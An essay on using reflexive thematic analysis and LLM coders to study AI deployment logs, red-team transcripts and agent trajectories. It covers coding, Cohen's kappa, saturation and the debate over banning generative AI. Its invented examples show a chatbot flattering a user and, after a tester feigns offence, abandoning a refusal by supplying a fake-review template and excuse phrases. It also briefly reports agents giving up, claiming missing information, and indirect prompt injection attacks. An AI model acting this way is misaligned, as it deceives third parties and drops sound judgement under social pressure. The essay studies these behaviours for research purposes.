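# Reflexive thematic analysis of AI deployment logs and red-team transcripts, and whether language models can replace human coders

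## Thematic analysis, coder agreement and the records that AI systems leave

Thematic analysis is a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning across a set of texts. Researchers in psychology, education and social work use it on interviews, survey answers and policy documents. AI developers and outside evaluators now have a similar job with far more text. They have thousands of transcripts and know roughly how often the system succeeded, but they also want to know what kinds of behaviour the transcripts contain.

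The UK government's AI Security Institute tested agents, AI systems that use tools and decide their own next steps, on 71 hacking exercises. The agents ran on nine models and produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, according to the institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Pass rates showed how often the agents failed, but the reasons were in the transcripts. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Several gave up on hard tasks, saying they had not been given enough information to solve them. Even at an hour per transcript, one person would need about three working years to read them all.

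### Coding a transcript

To compare passages from different transcripts, a reader has to mark what is in the text. Qualitative researchers do this by coding. A code is a short label for something of analytic interest in a piece of text.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a landlord has kept the deposit, and asks whether to sue. The chatbot replies that it cannot give legal advice, then lists the steps for filing a claim, drafts the letter and says the user has a strong case. The user replies, "great, filing tomorrow, you're basically my lawyer".

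One coder might put "disclaims legal advice" beside the chatbot's opening, "gives filing steps" beside the list and "user will act on answer" beside the last message. These are semantic codes, which record explicit meaning. Another coder might read the disclaimer and the letter together and write "warning as formality", because the chatbot then does what it has just declined to do. This is a latent code, which records a meaning that neither party stated.

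In *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, Joy, Braun and Clarke (2023) illustrate semantic and latent codes with examples from Eileen Joy's doctoral research on child protection in New Zealand. Joy applied the semantic code "Māori as hard to reach" to passages that explicitly described Māori that way, and the latent code "brown-washing" to what she interpreted as tokenistic attempts to include Māori words and concepts. Two careful readers would probably agree on most of the passages that belong under "Māori as hard to reach", but their use of "brown-washing" would depend much more on what they know and suspect.

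Coders also differ in where they get their codes. Inductive coding starts from the text, and the coder creates labels while reading. Deductive coding starts from ideas outside the text, such as a theory or an earlier study. An evaluator works deductively when reading the deposit conversation for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. That evaluator would code the remark about the strong case and might pass over the disclaimer. Either approach can use semantic or latent codes (Joy's final analysis was both latent and deductive), and both distinctions are matters of degree.

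### Three schools of thematic analysis

Researchers code data to develop themes, but those who say they do thematic analysis mean different things by "theme". Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Approaches to thematic analysis*, explain the difference with a survey that asked people with pernicious anaemia, a disease that limits absorption of vitamin B12, about doctors. "Experiences with GPs" would be a topic summary. It covers whatever respondents said on the subject, good and bad, and a researcher could have written it down before reading the answers. "GPs are dismissive and obstructive" is a pattern of shared meaning with one central idea, which a researcher had to develop by working through the answers. In chatbot logs, "legal questions" would be a topic summary. "Warnings that nobody is meant to heed" could be a pattern of shared meaning, and it might link the deposit conversation to medical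 and financial ones on unrelated topics.

The two psychologists sort the family into three schools. They describe textbook types, and admit that published work is messier.

In coding reliability thematic analysis, themes are typically topic summaries that the researchers decide on early. The researchers write a codebook that gives each code a label, a definition, instructions for recognising it, any exclusions and examples. Several coders, some of them ideally new to the subject, then apply the codebook independently. The researchers calculate how often the coders agree and treat high agreement as evidence that the coding is accurate. They regard a coder's own outlook as bias and use several coders to control it.

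Reflexive thematic analysis is Braun and Clarke's own version of thematic analysis. A theme has to be a pattern of shared meaning. The researcher often works alone and without a fixed codebook, and splits, merges and renames codes as their understanding grows. Themes come late in a six-phase process that runs from familiarisation to writing up. The analysis depends on the researcher's judgement, so it requires reflexivity, the continuing examination of how one's own position and assumptions shape the analysis. There is no single correct coding, so agreement between coders is not a sign of quality. Themes can still be stronger or weaker, and Braun and Clarke insist that the data limit what a researcher may claim.

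Codebook thematic analysis lies between these. One form, framework analysis, comes from applied social policy research, where teams that often included novices had to answer narrow questions about large datasets by a deadline. Coders share a codebook to divide the labour and chart the analysis as it develops, not to prove accuracy, and they do not have to report an agreement score. The themes are mostly topic summaries, though some versions let themes grow out of the coding. An AI evaluation team with a release date is in much the same position as those policy researchers.

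### Measuring coder agreement

Where researchers do measure agreement, the simplest figure is the share of texts that two coders labelled the same way. It can look impressive when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two coders judge whether a chatbot encouraged something illegal in each of 100 transcripts. Both say yes to 5 and no to 85. Of the other 10, each coder says yes to 5 that the other rejects. Raw agreement is 90 out of 100, or 0.90.

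Much of that would have happened anyway. Each coder said yes to 10 transcripts in all. If they had handed out their yeses at random, both would have said yes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would have said no with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The top of the fraction is how much the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have exceeded chance, so these two reached about 44% of the maximum. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

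There is no settled answer to whether a kappa of 0.44 is good. It counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, but *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that applies it, concedes that the scale's categories are arbitrary. The value also depends on how chance agreement is defined. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that Cohen's version treats each coder as tossing a weighted coin that comes up yes as often as that coder said yes. Another version of kappa assumes a fair coin and gives 0.80 on the same 100 transcripts.

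Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. If the coders had agreed on 45 yeses and 45 noes and still disagreed on the same 10 transcripts, Cohen's kappa would have been 0.80. For rare behaviour, Vanbelle and colleagues recommend looking at agreement on the positive cases only. In the worked case it is 0.50, meaning that when one coder says yes, the other also says yes half the time. A safety team looking for a rare harm probably cares more about this figure than about either kappa.

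None of these figures tells anyone who was right. Two coders who share the same misreading will score a perfect 1.

### Deployment logs, red-team transcripts and trajectories

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" to mean any record generated by the use of an AI system, including prompts, replies, reasoning, tool output and timestamps. These records differ considerably in whose words they contain, how long they are and who may see them.

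A deployment log records a conversation or task between an AI system and its real users. Conversations are often short. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with ChatGPT histories that 300 people requested under European data-access law and donated to the study. The WildChat conversations averaged 1.7 turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply), and the donated ones averaged 6.0. Part of the gap exists because donors had to be regular users, but a sample of WildChat's heavy users still averaged only 2.6.

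Companies hold most deployment logs, and even there people may not read them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations in which automated tools sorted the messages and the researchers read none. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let three outside research groups run studies on roughly 250,000 conversations each, but showed them only aggregated results. Researchers who want to read conversations themselves mostly use public collections. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, sampled 100,000 of the 1,039,785 conversations in a WildChat release. However, WildChat's users knew that others would see what they wrote, and Anthropic found that the collection leans towards casual and creative use.

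A red-team transcript records a deliberate attempt to make an AI system behave badly, so the human side of the conversation is a performance. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 crowdworkers to provoke an AI assistant and published 38,961 of their attacks, most of them one to four turns long. Conversations were similarly short in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), where 48 students attacked a model using an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts per conversation. About 80% of the attacks in the 2022 study came from about 50 people, so a pattern that recurs across thousands of transcripts may be a few workers' habit.

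The attacker may be a program. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. The attacker can also be absent from the conversation. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack AI agents by planting hostile instructions in emails, files and web pages that the agents would read while working for somebody else. The organisers gave the full data to two government institutes, in Britain and the United States, and gave each company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. They released 95 successful attacks to the public.

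A trajectory is the step-by-step record of an agent's messages, reasoning and tool use on one task. A person may write only the first instruction, and much of the rest can be text that neither the person nor the agent wrote. *SearchAuditor* (2026) draws on 1,243 trajectories of web-searching agents, which averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Tool output, such as the text of web pages, made up three quarters of the average record. Coding agents can leave even longer records. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reports an average of about 3 million characters per trajectory across 3,973 raw trajectories.

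Evaluators can usually read the trajectories that their own tests produce, and researchers have released many from public benchmarks. These trajectories may still lack the model's reasoning, because the leading companies typically withhold the raw text. Trajectories from paying customers are also deployment logs, so the same privacy limits apply. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a method meant to preserve the privacy of the roughly 235,000 people involved.

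### What an LLM coder does

An LLM coder is a large language model (LLM) used to code text, build themes or both. In the simplest setup, a researcher writes a prompt with the codebook and one transcript, the model returns a label, and a script repeats this for every transcript. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), the model labels each turn of a trajectory and quotes the text that supports each label, so a person can check the label. A prompt that looks for one defined signal, such as refusal, is a kind of scanner.

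The researcher can also leave out the codebook and ask the model to propose codes, which changes how the result should be checked. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing the model's labels with those of human coders when both follow the same guide. When the model has drafted the codes, researchers have to review the list of codes, for instance for overlaps or wrong levels of abstraction.

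"Replacing human coders" can mean at least two things, and an argument for one may not support the other. One is replacing the second coder, so that a person and a model code the same texts independently and the researcher computes kappa between them. This only makes sense within coding reliability thematic analysis, because the other schools do not use a second coder to check accuracy. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026) mentions a 2024 proposal to treat repeated runs of a model as independent coders, to complement human checks. But runs of one model share any blind spots it has, so agreement among them is mainly evidence of consistency.

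A model can also replace all the coders. In the Anthropic programme, a researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher saw the resulting categories with their percentages. People still chose the question and interpreted the answer. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes leaving more of the work to people, who define and interpret the codes, write the rubric that the model applies, and rule on disputed cases. This arrangement was tried out on interviews about mathematics education.

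With a tool like *DeTAILS* (2025), the model suggests codes and themes, and the analyst verifies, refines and interprets them, so in principle it replaces nobody. How much of the judgement the analyst keeps probably depends on whether they read the data before seeing the suggestions. Someone who opens the deposit conversation and finds "disclaims legal advice" already filled in may accept it because it is accurate, and never arrive at "warning as formality".

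## How reflexive thematic analysis works and why it rejects agreement scores

In the mid-2000s many psychologists sorted interviews into themes, but few explained how they did it. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke's guide, *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (2006), set out six phases and became the standard reference. Many researchers who cited it then did things Braun and Clarke oppose, such as fixing a codebook in advance or computing kappa. Braun and Clarke later added the word "reflexive" to distinguish their version.

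In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke accept some of the blame, conceding that their 2006 paper did not fully explain its assumptions. In that paper they even asked, for some purposes, for themes that accurately reflect a whole dataset, language they avoid in later work. Where the papers differ, the later ones are the better guide.

### The six phases, on an invented example

Suppose a company pays testers to talk a chatbot into small acts of dishonesty, and an analyst has forty of the transcripts. The research question is what happens to a refusal once the tester objects to it.

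In one transcript, the tester asks for a five-star review of a bakery they have never visited. The chatbot declines because a review should come from a real customer. The tester replies that the bakery belongs to their sister, who may have to close it, and takes offence at the word "liar", which the chatbot never used. The chatbot answers, "I'm so sorry, I didn't mean to suggest you were being dishonest." It then offers a template, "The (item) was the best I've had in years", in which the tester only has to fill in the item.

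In the first phase, familiarisation, the analyst reads all forty transcripts, preferably more than once, before coding any of them. Terry and Hayfield (2025), in *Reflexive thematic analysis and men's embodiment following injury or illness*, demonstrate the method using interviews with fifteen men. They advise writing notes on a blank page, because writing in the margins restricts the reader's thinking, and including one's own reactions. A note on the bakery transcript might read: "Why apologise? The refusal was fine. I liked the apology, then noticed that the review was nearly written." Braun and Clarke warn against skipping this phase or reading selectively, and say that the time it takes is one reason why qualitative samples are small. An evaluator with 6,390 novel-length transcripts would struggle to complete even this phase.

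In the second phase, coding, the analyst reads every transcript and labels anything that might be relevant to the research question. Each code captures one idea, and a passage can have several codes. The analyst's background starts to show in this phase. Suppose two people code the bakery transcript separately. One spent ten years handling complaints for a phone company. The other is a security tester, who breaks into companies' offices and networks at their request.

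| Passage | Complaints handler | Security tester |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, with its reason | turned away with no alternative | reason shows what to get around |
| Tester's objection | customer feels accused | pressure through an invented injury |
| Apology | apologising to keep the peace | accepts a charge it could deny |
| Template | goodwill gesture | same review with one word missing |

Neither analyst has been careless. The complaints handler has watched companies give callers vouchers because they were upset, whether or not the company was at fault, so the template looks familiar. The security tester has used sad stories to get past receptionists and recognises one here. Both would probably also accept plainer codes, such as "declines to write review".

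Codes also change during the work. The complaints handler might use "apologises" for a dozen transcripts, then notice that some of the apologies are for the refusal and others express sympathy for the user's bad day. The handler then has to split the code in two and recode those transcripts. Joy and colleagues describe a larger change. Between two rounds of coding, Eileen Joy dropped some of Michel Foucault's theoretical ideas and took up the concept of epistemic power. After that, some of the old codes were no longer relevant. Joy had at first resisted going back because it felt like regression.

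Braun and Clarke renamed the third phase from "searching for themes" to "generating initial themes" because the old name suggested that themes lie in the data waiting to be found. In this phase, the analyst groups codes that seem to belong together. The complaints handler puts "goodwill gesture" and "apologising to keep the peace" with codes from other transcripts. In one of these, the chatbot refuses to invent an illness to excuse a late essay, then apologises for sounding suspicious and lists "phrases students often use". A first candidate theme might be "the apology comes before giving way". Analysts expect to discard several candidates.

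In the fourth phase, the analyst develops and reviews the candidate themes by checking them against the coded passages and then the whole dataset. Terry and Hayfield treat this partly as a guard against cherry-picking. In the invented study, the complaints handler finds nine transcripts in which testers repeated the demand or swore, and the chatbot apologised but did not give in. It gave way when a tester treated the refusal as an insult. The candidate theme was therefore wrong about what mattered, and the analyst rebuilds it around the insult.

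In the fifth phase, the analyst defines and names the themes, writing a paragraph on each, which also tests the theme. If there is little to say, the theme is probably thin, and if the paragraph can't be kept short, the theme may be a topic summary or several themes at once. The paragraph here could read: "When a tester presents a refusal as a personal slight, the chatbot's replies acknowledge the slight and make up for it by providing part of what the chatbot had refused in another form, such as a template or a list of phrases." Terry and Hayfield suggest building the name from a quotation and an explanation, which might give "'I didn't mean to suggest': making amends for a refusal".

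In the sixth phase, writing up, the analyst chooses extracts and argues from them. Two common failures are printing extracts without interpreting them and paraphrasing them without adding anything. The analyst should also disclose that, having once handled complaints, they may be quick to see an apology as a concession. If the written argument is not coherent, the analyst goes back to an earlier phase. Braun and Clarke describe the phases as guidelines and expect analysts to move back and forth between them.

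### What the theme adds to a topic summary

The analyst could have grouped the same forty transcripts under the heading "Responses to objections" and reported that the chatbot sometimes held firm, sometimes apologised and sometimes gave partial help. That report would be true and might be useful to a developer. But as with "Experiences with GPs", the analyst could have written this heading before reading anything.

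The theme "Making amends for a refusal" connects the bakery template with the list of phrases for the late essay, and leaves out the apologies that had nothing to do with a slight. It also commits the analyst to an explanation that others can dispute. A developer would learn from the topic summary that the chatbot sometimes gives way, but would learn from the theme to look at how it responds to false accusations.

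Getting from a topic to a theme can take several attempts. Terry and Hayfield began with a cluster of codes about fatigue, which was only a topic. Their next version, "Fatigue disrupts the performance of abled masculinity", had a central idea, but fatigue was a small part of what the men had described. They then tried "meanings of masculinity change with shifting capabilities", which could also cover other physical changes but was still a prototype. Braun and Clarke describe themes as outputs of the analysis rather than inputs to it, so an analyst who has the themes before coding starts almost certainly has topic summaries.

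How often a pattern occurs does not determine whether it is a theme. Braun and Clarke say there is no cut-off by which a pattern found in 50% of the data is a theme and one found in 47% is not. They mention a study of how lesbian and gay parents appeared on 26 talk shows, in which Clarke's six key themes each occurred in between 2 and 22 of the shows. An AI evaluator may find this freedom awkward, because a theme found in three of forty transcripts can be the most important finding in the report but gives no basis for saying how often the chatbot behaves that way.

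### The argument against agreement scores

Suppose a reviewer asks for Cohen's kappa between the complaints handler and the security tester. Their codes in the table have no labels in common, so observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0, which makes kappa 0.

Braun and Clarke's objection to the request rests on their view, set out in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, that meaning arises when a researcher reads the data with a particular background and theory, and is not already in the data. If that is right, the bakery transcript contains no correct code for the two analysts to converge on, so their disagreement is not error. The kappa of 0 is accurate, but on this view there is no reason to try to reduce the disagreement it measures.

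Braun and Clarke also doubt that a high agreement score would show much, because in their view it demonstrates "at best" that the coders have learned to code in the same way. The two analysts could get a high score by defining "offers partial help" as any reply that supplies some of what the chatbot has declined to supply, practising on ten transcripts, discussing their mismatches and starting again. Guest, Bunce and Johnson did something similar in a 2006 interview study. Two researchers applied a codebook, the team resolved the discrepancies and revised the codebook, and the second attempt reached a kappa of 0.82.

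Requiring agreement also limits what a code can capture. For two people to apply a code the same way from a written definition, it has to stay close to what the text explicitly says. One of Braun and Clarke's examples is a code called "experimentation", from research on how African American men seek health care. Coders were told to apply it to any mention of research studies, guinea pigs or teaching hospitals. Another is "denial", from a diabetes study, which its researchers classed as a conceptual code. They applied it to remarks such as "They just don't want to admit that, okay, we have this disease", in which the speaker more or less describes denial outright. In the bakery study, trained coders would agree on when to apply "offers partial help", but probably not on when to apply "goodwill gesture".

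The case against agreement scores depends mostly on the view of meaning, which is a philosophical position and not a finding. That view is persuasive for a code like "goodwill gesture" but much less so for "declines to write review", because a coder who overlooks the refusal has missed something that is there, and a second coder might have caught it. Reflexive analysts use plain codes like this too. The pernicious anaemia study that Braun and Clarke use as their teaching example relied mostly on semantic coding. So at least some reflexive coding must be open to ordinary mistakes.

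The argument about training also depends on Braun and Clarke's view of meaning. Doctors train one another to classify fractures the same way, but the training doesn't create the fractures. Braun and Clarke could answer that a goodwill gesture, unlike a fracture, exists only when someone interprets it, but that repeats their original premise. Their claim about shallow codes is plausible given the published codebooks they cite. A stronger test would be to have people code the same data both ways and compare what they learned.

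### How the tradition judges quality instead

Braun and Clarke mainly judge a study by whether its question, assumptions about knowledge, version of thematic analysis and checks fit together. *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) compares this to giving a dinner party. Porridge is good food, but British guests who get it for dinner will expect an explanation. A study that treats meaning as socially constructed and then describes its efforts to minimise bias should likewise explain why it combines the two.

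They report that this happens often. The 2006 paper had over 190,000 citations on Google Scholar by March 2024. They reviewed 31 papers from one health journal that cited their work, and only two of the 31 described their method as reflexive. Topic summaries were common, even in papers that claimed to use the reflexive approach, and few of the papers were good throughout.

A second standard is a reflexive account, in which researchers say what they brought to the analysis. One team in the review compared how two New Zealand news sites covered climate change and health. The team told readers it had expected the commercially owned site to be more sensational. Readers can then check whether the researchers simply found what they expected. An analyst who works for the chatbot's developer could disclose their expectations in the same way.

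Researchers also need to engage deeply with the data, by spending time with it and being willing to recode and start themes again. Colleagues can help as "critical friends", who question an interpretation and offer others without having to agree on one. For example, the security tester might ask the complaints handler whether "goodwill gesture" is too kind a name for handing over most of a fake review. If the two end up with entirely different themes, Terry and Hayfield advise them not to despair, because the discussion deepens the analysis.

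Each theme should have a central idea and be clearly distinct from the others. Some papers in the 2024 review reported 20 to 30 themes and subthemes, which left no room to develop any of them. In *One size fits all?* Braun and Clarke give journal editors twenty questions to ask, including whether the extracts support the claims made about them.

That last question is the most useful one for an outsider, since anybody with the extracts can try to answer it. The other standards are harder to verify. An analyst can write a reflexive paragraph with little effort, and readers cannot see how long the analyst spent with the transcripts. Relying on these standards therefore requires more trust in the analyst than a reader of safety research may want to give, though that doesn't make the standards wrong.

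### Why saturation is a poor stopping rule

Qualitative researchers often have to justify how much data they used. Many say they reached saturation, the point at which new data add no new codes or themes. They often cite a study by Guest and colleagues, in which the first six interviews yielded 94% of the codes that turned out to be frequent and the first twelve yielded 97%. Other researchers turned twelve interviews into a rule, although Guest and colleagues had pointed out that their aims were narrow, their interviewees fairly similar and their questions much the same each time.

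Braun and Clarke first object that "nothing new" only makes sense if the data hold a fixed stock of meaning that can run out. Joy found new things when coding the same documents and interviews a second time. Braun and Clarke also suspect that coarse codes make saturation easy to reach. In a study of 25 interviews, Hennink and colleagues had identified the range of common issues after nine. But they needed between 16 and 24 interviews to fully understand the rarer and more abstract codes, and they never fully understood some of them. When researchers use their interview questions as themes, saturation is practically guaranteed.

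*Demystification and Actualisation of Data Saturation in Qualitative Research Through Thematic Analysis* (Naeem, Ozuem and colleagues) disagrees with Braun and Clarke, defending saturation as a way to ensure that findings are robust and that researchers have used their data fully. Tight (2024), in *Saturation*, is closer to Braun and Clarke and complains that researchers often claim saturation as dogma, without evidence.

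AI transcripts call for caution under any theory of meaning, because a small sample can easily miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, the chance that twelve randomly chosen ones contain no example of it is 0.99¹², or about 89%. A reader would need about 300 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Red-team collections can also mislead when a few prolific attackers wrote most of the transcripts, as in the 2022 crowdworker study. A reader might stop finding new tactics only because the same people keep repeating theirs.

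Braun and Clarke suggest using "information power", a concept from Malterud and colleagues, instead of saturation. The more relevant information each participant or document holds, the fewer the researcher needs. This doesn't set a sample size in advance, so the analyst has to decide when to stop and defend that decision.

### When agreement checks make sense

The psychologists O'Connor and Joffe (2020) argue that agreement checks make coding more systematic and transparent, and prompt teams to talk and examine their assumptions. On this view, a low kappa is a reason to discuss the coding, even for a team that doesn't believe each passage has one correct code.

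This seems to me the strongest reply if one takes it a little further.

 

If only the complaints handler can recognise a "goodwill gesture", even after explaining it and giving examples, the code may record a private association. The idea can at least be taught if the security tester learns to apply it. A developer who wants to act on the theme needs that, because other people will have to recognise the behaviour in new transcripts.

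Critical friends can discuss the coding without calculating an agreement score, and that may be enough for a small study with plenty of extracts. It isn't enough when the conclusion is a count, because a finding such as "The chatbot made amends after 12% of refusals" is of little use if another team reads the same transcripts and gets 30%. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), writing for human-computer interaction researchers, likewise treat agreement scores as suitable for some studies and unnecessary for others.

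Braun and Clarke mostly accept this division of labour. They regard both saturation and reliability checks as coherent within coding reliability thematic analysis. They suggest that a codebook or coding reliability approach might have suited one study better than reflexive thematic analysis, since it set out to list what mental health patients found helpful and unhelpful about routine progress questionnaires. They recommend framework analysis to researchers who know in advance what information they need. Although they call the insights that coding reliability work can produce limited, they would not object to a safety team computing kappa when it wants to know how often a chatbot abandons a refusal, as long as the team does not call the result reflexive.

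### What an LLM coder would have to meet

A model that applies "offers partial help" to a million transcripts is doing codebook work, and the conditions below do not apply to it. They apply to a model that is supposed to do reflexive thematic analysis. Joy and colleagues write that nobody can perform the method "robotically, or mechanically", and the founders have since rejected generative AI for it outright. The method assumes the following about whoever does the coding:

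1. The coder knows the whole dataset before coding any of it. A script that sends a model one transcript at a time does not meet this condition.
2. The coder can interpret, which means coding what a passage implies or takes for granted as well as what it states.
3. The coder reads from a particular position. The complaints handler's codes came out of ten years of phone calls. An LLM coder would need something that does the same work, and the people using it would need to know what that is.
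4. The coder can examine how this position shapes the analysis and report it truthfully. A model can easily write a reflexive statement, but the statement is only useful if it describes what actually influenced the codes.
5. The coder revises codes as understanding grows, and returns to transcripts that are already coded.
6. The themes come out of the coding. A model that gets its themes from the prompt, or drafts them from the first few transcripts and files the rest underneath, is producing topic summaries.
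7. The coder judges importance by the research question. A pattern in three transcripts may matter more than one in thirty.
8. Another good analyst could read the same data differently, so a model's agreement with a person does not show that its codes are right.
9. Somebody answers for the interpretation, including the decision to stop.

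## The case for keeping language models out of reflexive analysis

Braun and Clarke do not think a language model can do reflexive analysis. They said so in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an open letter published in *Qualitative Inquiry* in December 2025. They wrote it with Tanisha Jowsey, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine, and 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries backed it.

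The letter gives three grounds for keeping generative AI out of reflexive analysis. The first is that generative AI cannot make meaning, because it is "simulated intelligence only" and predicts text from statistical patterns without understanding the world or the language. The second is that qualitative research should remain "a distinctly human practice". The third is that the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. Goh (2026), who runs an AI analysis company, attacks the rest of the letter in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* but takes the third ground seriously, writing that workers in Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere often do such jobs in brutal conditions for poverty wages.

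The signatories conclude that generative AI is "inappropriate in all phases" of reflexive analysis, "including initial coding". De Paoli (2025) quotes this conclusion in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* in order to dispute it. The signatories' position rules out having a model draft codes for the forty transcripts about dishonesty, even if an analyst then reads every transcript and corrects the drafts.

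### The argument from method

According to the letter, reflexive thematic analysis requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", so using generative AI for it is "not methodologically congruent". Congruence is the fit between a study's parts by which Braun and Clarke judge any research. The argument has four steps:

1. In reflexive thematic analysis, every interpretive step has to come from someone who reads from a position, can examine that position and can answer for the reading.
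2. A language model is not such an interpreter.
3. Every phase of the analysis involves interpretation, beginning with the first codes.
4. An analyst who hands any phase to a model is therefore not doing reflexive thematic analysis, however good the model's output is.

Suppose a model gives the chatbot's fill-in-the-blank bakery review the same code as the complaints handler, "goodwill gesture". The handler can say which phone calls the idea came from. When the security tester objects that the name is too kind, the handler can defend it or give it up, and may lose professional standing if it was careless. The model can also produce a defence, but it would probably write an equally good one for the alternative code "same review with one word missing". By the time a reader asks about the code, the company may have withdrawn the model. The two codes are identical and therefore equally good,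 but only the handler's has someone accountable for it, much as a statement from somebody who was not at the scene is not a witness statement even if it is true.

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) used reflexive analysis to study 24 people who regularly turned to chatbots for emotional support. One researcher interviewed all of them and coded the interviews and their 92 diary entries before coding the 75 chats they had shared. That researcher kept a reflexive journal and told readers that they occasionally used chatbots for emotional support themselves. The team discussed four versions of the themes from the chats. It concluded that the chatbots' uniformly personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to build trust and discourage people from remembering that they were talking to a machine. A reader who finds this conclusion too harsh or too kind knows something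 about who reached it and on what basis.

### Which premise carries the weight

Critics of the letter often dispute its claim that models do not understand. De Paoli calls that claim metaphysical and would instead ask whether an artificial system's analysis comes close enough to a human analyst's. The approach borrows from Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of what they can do.

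The second premise can survive even if the critics are right and a model understands the bakery transcript as well as any person does, because it also requires the interpreter to be accountable. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) holds, without relying on any theory of understanding, that a model lacks "a reliable social identity" and cannot be reflexively accountable in the way a person can. The letter's claim about simulated intelligence is therefore stronger than its argument about method needs.

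The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that the method needs an accountable interpreter at every step. An obvious objection is that this is only a definition. Braun and Clarke developed the method and can say what counts as an instance of it, but an evaluator could do the same work just as well with a model and call it something else.

Instead of an agreement score, reflexive analysts offer readers an interpreter who has read everything, has disclosed where they stand and will answer questions. If a team has a model do the coding and skips the agreement check, arguing that the analysis is interpretive, readers get neither the score nor the interpreter. This is a good reason to accept the premise in some form, whatever one thinks about machine understanding.

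This argument does not justify banning models from every phase. A complaints handler who codes all forty transcripts alone, and only then looks at a model's codes to see what they missed, can still answer for every theme. To rule this out, the signatories need to show that any contact with a model's suggestions spoils the interpretation. The best evidence for that comes from discussions described in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), where two groups of participants argued that researchers who do not do the open coding by hand miss the chance to get to know the data. That is a strong objection to having a model code first, but it hardly applies to a handler who has already coded every transcript. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, and Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, both reject the blanket ban, though they share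 at least some of the concern for reflexivity.

### Why accuracy does not settle it

*LLMs for Qualitative and Mixed-Methods Social Network Analysis* (2026) distinguishes capability claims, which are about what current models can do and may be out of date in a year, from methodological commitments, which are about what qualitative research requires. The argument from method is a methodological commitment, so it would hold even if models never made a mistake.

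Goh's main evidence, a study of 371 classroom transcripts in which an AI system agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time, therefore does not answer this objection. That would be an impressive result in coding reliability thematic analysis. But Braun and Clarke do not accept agreement as a sign of quality even between two people, so they have no reason to accept it between a person and a machine.

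The signatories can't rest their case on accuracy either. Jowsey also led an experiment in which Microsoft's Copilot chatbot did badly at thematic analysis, but the letter's argument doesn't depend on how well a chatbot performs. If models stopped inventing quotations, people who had rejected them for doing so should be prepared to change their minds, but the objection that nobody is responsible for the interpretation would remain.

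### Opacity, error and misplaced trust

Other critics rely on claims that evidence could overturn. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) looked for sound practice in coding with generative AI and found little. They report that most published studies leave out essentials such as the model, its settings or the prompts, and that many recommend "human-AI collaboration" without documenting what the human did. Better reporting would only partly help with commercial models, because companies replace them quickly and keep the training data and much else secret. Couto Teixeira and colleagues conclude that generative AI "in its current opaque form" cannot meet two established standards for interpretive research, confirmability (whether others can trace the findings back to the data) and dependability (whether others can follow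 and audit the process).

De Paoli replies that people board aeroplanes without knowing how they work. But passengers have good evidence that aeroplanes usually land safely. Reflexive themes have no comparable record, since on Braun and Clarke's view there is no correct theme to compare them with. Readers have to judge the process instead, so it matters more that they can see it.

Secrecy about training also makes a reflexive account hard to write. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* warns that models can reproduce dominant interpretations and may fall back on majority assumptions. A model may therefore bring a slant to the transcripts, as the complaints handler does. The handler can trace that slant to ten years in a call centre, but the model's user can only guess where the model's slant comes from.

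A researcher can fix some of this by running a model whose weights are public, keeping a copy of that version, and publishing the prompts and settings. De Paoli published the prompts, settings and code for an analysis of the same kind. These steps answer most of the complaint about documentation, though a saved copy still does not explain why the model produced "goodwill gesture".

Couto Teixeira and colleagues also argue that checking for errors takes up much of the time that models save. Models produce plausible text whether or not it is correct, so someone has to check the codes the model applied and look for any it missed. This warning is fair, but it is hard to apply to reflexive analysis. A model that misses "declines to write review" has made an error, but it is much less clear what would make it an error to miss "goodwill gesture", which the security tester never thought of either.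 The argument from error is therefore strongest against the kind of coding that the open letter does not object to.

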